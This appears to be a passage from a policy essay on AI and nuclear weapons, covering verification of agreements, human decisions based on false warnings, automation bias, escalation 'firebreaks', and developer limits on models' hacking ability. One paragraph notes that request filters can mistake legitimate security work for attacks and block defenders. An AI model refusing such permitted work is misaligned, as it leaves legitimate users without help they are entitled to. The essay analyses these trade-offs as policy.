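Even a binding agreement would be hard to verify. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* considers international limits on AI in nuclear systems unlikely, because verification would be daunting even with highly intrusive inspections. Perry World House is more hopeful, arguing that militaries absorb new technology slowly, so an agreement wouldn't go out of date as fast as AI models do. It also argues that commercial AI already has partly public testing standards that an agreement could refer to.

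### Humans can decide on false information

A pledge that humans will decide whether to launch nuclear weapons doesn't ensure that they have accurate information. If Brzezinski had passed the false warning of 2,200 missiles on to President Carter, and Carter had ordered retaliation, a human would have been in control throughout. The American policy of 2022 is broader than most because it covers actions that inform the decision as well as those that carry it out, but an officer who passed on false information from a corrupted screen would still comply with it.

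AI can make the problem worse even if nobody has tampered with it. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation warns of automation bias, or excessive trust in AI. Slovic and Lin add in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (2026) that AI can overwhelm leaders with information in a crisis. The use of AI is also growing. STRATCOM's commander said in March that AI and machine learning are "now integral" to the command's mission, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026).

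Human control would be a stronger safeguard if it came with rules about evidence. For instance, a state could require that confirmation of a report arrive by a route that shares no computer with the original. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) also argues that agreements have to turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. The association's earlier article on the nuclear balance suggests talks on automated "firebreaks" to stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation. Firebreaks could restrain a state's own AI, but they would not help a president who believed a false report.

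### Limits on AI models

Governments and developers can also try to keep strong hacking ability away from attackers. A developer can refuse dangerous requests, give its best security model only to vetted users and cut off customers who misuse it. In one test, OpenAI's ordinary filters stopped GPT-5.5 from making any progress on attacks. These limits also give defenders time to use the strongest models first.

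Vetting users and filtering requests can also hinder defenders. A small supplier of military parts may need a strong model to find flaws in its own systems, but lack the connections to get approval. A filter can also mistake legitimate security work for an attack. These problems are reasons to make vetting quick and open to small companies, not to abandon it.

These limits do not work for open-weight models, because their developers cannot recall the copies, just as ARTEX's author could not. AISI found that leading open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months, so limits on closed models may give defenders only about that much time. That delay is very useful for a web browser that its developers can patch within days, but a nuclear system that needs a year to certify a repair could still be unpatched when the delay ends.

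Developers could test open-weight models for hacking ability before release and hold back the dangerous ones. But American rules alone would not be enough, because many of the best models come from Chinese companies and attackers anywhere can download a model released in any country. The United States and China could use their new dialogue to discuss a common test, though their rivalry makes that harder. In the interview about Shenzhen, Bessent also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.
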